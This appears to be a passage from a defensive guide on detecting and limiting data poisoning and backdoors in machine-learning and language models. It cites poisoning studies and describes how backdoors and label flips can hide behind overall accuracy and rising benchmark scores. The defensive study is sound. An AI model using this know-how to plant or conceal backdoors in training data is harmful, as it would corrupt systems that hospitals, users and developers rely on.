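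Other methods certify ordinary training without a vote. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds how far a limited number of altered records could move the weights at each step, but the bounds can become so wide that the guarantee is useless. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues avoid this in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) by treating the whole training run as one optimisation problem and searching for the worst possible attack. They tested very simple models on 80 to 320 training records. On one set of 100 records, their software could prove the worst case within an hour only when fewer than six labels were changed. Earlier methods of this type could not guarantee any correct answers on such small datasets.

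The worst case is much easier to find for a temperature. The quantity that temperature scaling minimizes, up to a constant factor, is

$$\sum_i \left[ \ln \sum_j e^{z_{ij}/T} - \frac{z_{i,y_i}}{T} \right]$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the raw score of answer *j* in case *i*, and $y_i$ is the recorded answer. The labels appear only in the last term, so they affect the temperature only through the total raw score of the recorded answers. To find the worst *r* label changes, the engineer ranks the cases by how much a different label could raise or lower that total and takes the top *r*. In the earlier example, the model always gave the same confidence, and its answers matched 800 of 1,000 labels. If at most 20 of those labels are false, the correct number is between 780 and 820, so the calibrated confidence of 80% is off by at most two percentage points.

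For language models, voting has worked better in practice than it is guaranteed to. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), an attacker manipulated 10% of a preference dataset. When the target was Donald Trump, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single small OLMo model and 1.5% of the time against 20 models voting on each token. But producing one answer requires running all 20 models.

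### Tests after tuning

Engineers can also run the model on the same trusted cases before and after tuning, and review the cases where its answer changed. Suppose both versions are right on 440 of 500 scans. Tuning could still have corrected 12 mistakes and introduced 12 new ones. If 11 of the new mistakes involve the same rare disease, the hospital should look closely at the tuning data for that disease.

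This comparison does not reveal faults that the model had before tuning, or a backdoor whose trigger is not in the test cases. The model audits in *Phantom Transfer* could also miss a backdoor if the tests did not include its trigger.

Measuring accuracy separately for each class can reveal damage that overall accuracy does not show. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at intersections in Melbourne. Cars made up 84% of the recordings and trucks less than 3%. Changing the labels on 48 truck recordings to "car" made the network classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

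Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, weighted by the class's share of the test cases. If an attack affects only one class, with share β, the loss in overall accuracy is

$$\Delta = \beta\,(a_{\text{before}} - a_{\text{after}}) \le \beta$$

where *a* is the accuracy for that class. The loss therefore cannot exceed the class's share of cases, whatever model the engineer uses. For trucks, the limit is less than three percentage points, which could pass for ordinary variation between training runs. A disease that accounts for 1% of scans could disappear from the hospital's diagnoses at a cost of one point.

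The 48 labels were only 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the roughly 182 truck recordings used for training. The attack might therefore need to change many more labels in a dataset where trucks are common, and Dahme tested only one small network. Still, a table of results by vehicle type would have exposed the attack immediately, provided that the test labels were correct. Such a check needs few test cases, because a model that is normally right on 90% of trucks would get five or fewer out of ten right only about once in 600 tests.

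### Benchmarks that reward bad data

A company may vet a dataset by checking whether it raises the model's score on a public benchmark. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* shows that an attacker can exploit this. After fine-tuning on poisoned data, the models scored higher in all 30 combinations of task, model and attack scenario, and the planted backdoor worked in 82% to 100% of tests. The attacker had also tampered with the benchmark in some scenarios, but scores rose by 2 to 37 percentage points even when the benchmark was untouched.

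The models had only three to four billion parameters, and the researchers ran each combination once. Even so, a higher score is poor evidence that a dataset is safe. Suppliers can't tailor their data to a private test set, but testing with one will reveal a backdoor only if the set happens to contain the trigger. The company should keep the test cases out of its tuning data.

### Recalibrating on cases from use

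The hospital can regularly draw a random sample of recent scans, have radiologists diagnose them without seeing the program's answers, and refit the temperature or threshold using those diagnoses. The new sample reflects current patients and is unaffected by any tampering with the old file. If the new setting differs greatly from the old one, the hospital should find out why before using either.

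The sample has to be large enough to tell a real drop in coverage from chance. When the intruder replaced the 50 highest scores in a file of 1,000, coverage fell from 90% to 85%. Allowing for chance variation in the original threshold, that drop is about three standard deviations with 500 fresh cases, but only about one and a half with 100, which could easily happen by chance.

If radiologists normally see only the scans on which the program is unsure, the hospital will have few independent diagnoses for checking the program's confident predictions. Recalibrating on the available diagnoses would then miss confident mistakes, so radiologists must also review some of the scans on which the program is confident.

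Recalibrating on fresh cases can correct a temperature or a threshold, but it does not remove a backdoor from the weights. It is also a poor safeguard if outsiders supply the labels. For example, a chatbot company that recalibrates on users' votes gives attackers another way to tamper with the model.

### Small calibration sets and large fine-tuning collections

Replacing a small calibration set is often easier than defending it. If radiologists can diagnose 500 new scans, the hospital can collect a new calibration set as carefully as it would a reference set and discard the file it cannot verify. If it has to keep the old file, it can calculate how far a given number of false labels could move the temperature or threshold, but the file is too small to divide among many models.

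An engineer compressing a model can replace doubtful calibration text with passages from the company's own documents, then compare the original and compressed models on every language and task that matters to users.

Nobody can collect a fine-tuning dataset of two million examples again, so a reference set is more useful for judging the tuned model than for replacing the data. It should cover rare subjects and requests the model ought to refuse. Having several models vote is practical for small classifiers, but running 20 copies of a large chatbot is expensive.

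Developers can also limit how many examples they accept from each contributor. The success of a backdoor attack seems to depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, so the limit should be a fixed number rather than a percentage. With a limit of 25 per account, an attacker would need ten accounts to supply 250 examples. This helps only if accounts are hard to create, and it doesn't protect against a contractor who writes most of the data. In that case, developers could have a second contractor write examples on the same subjects, tune a copy of the model on each set, and examine the questions that the two copies answer differently.
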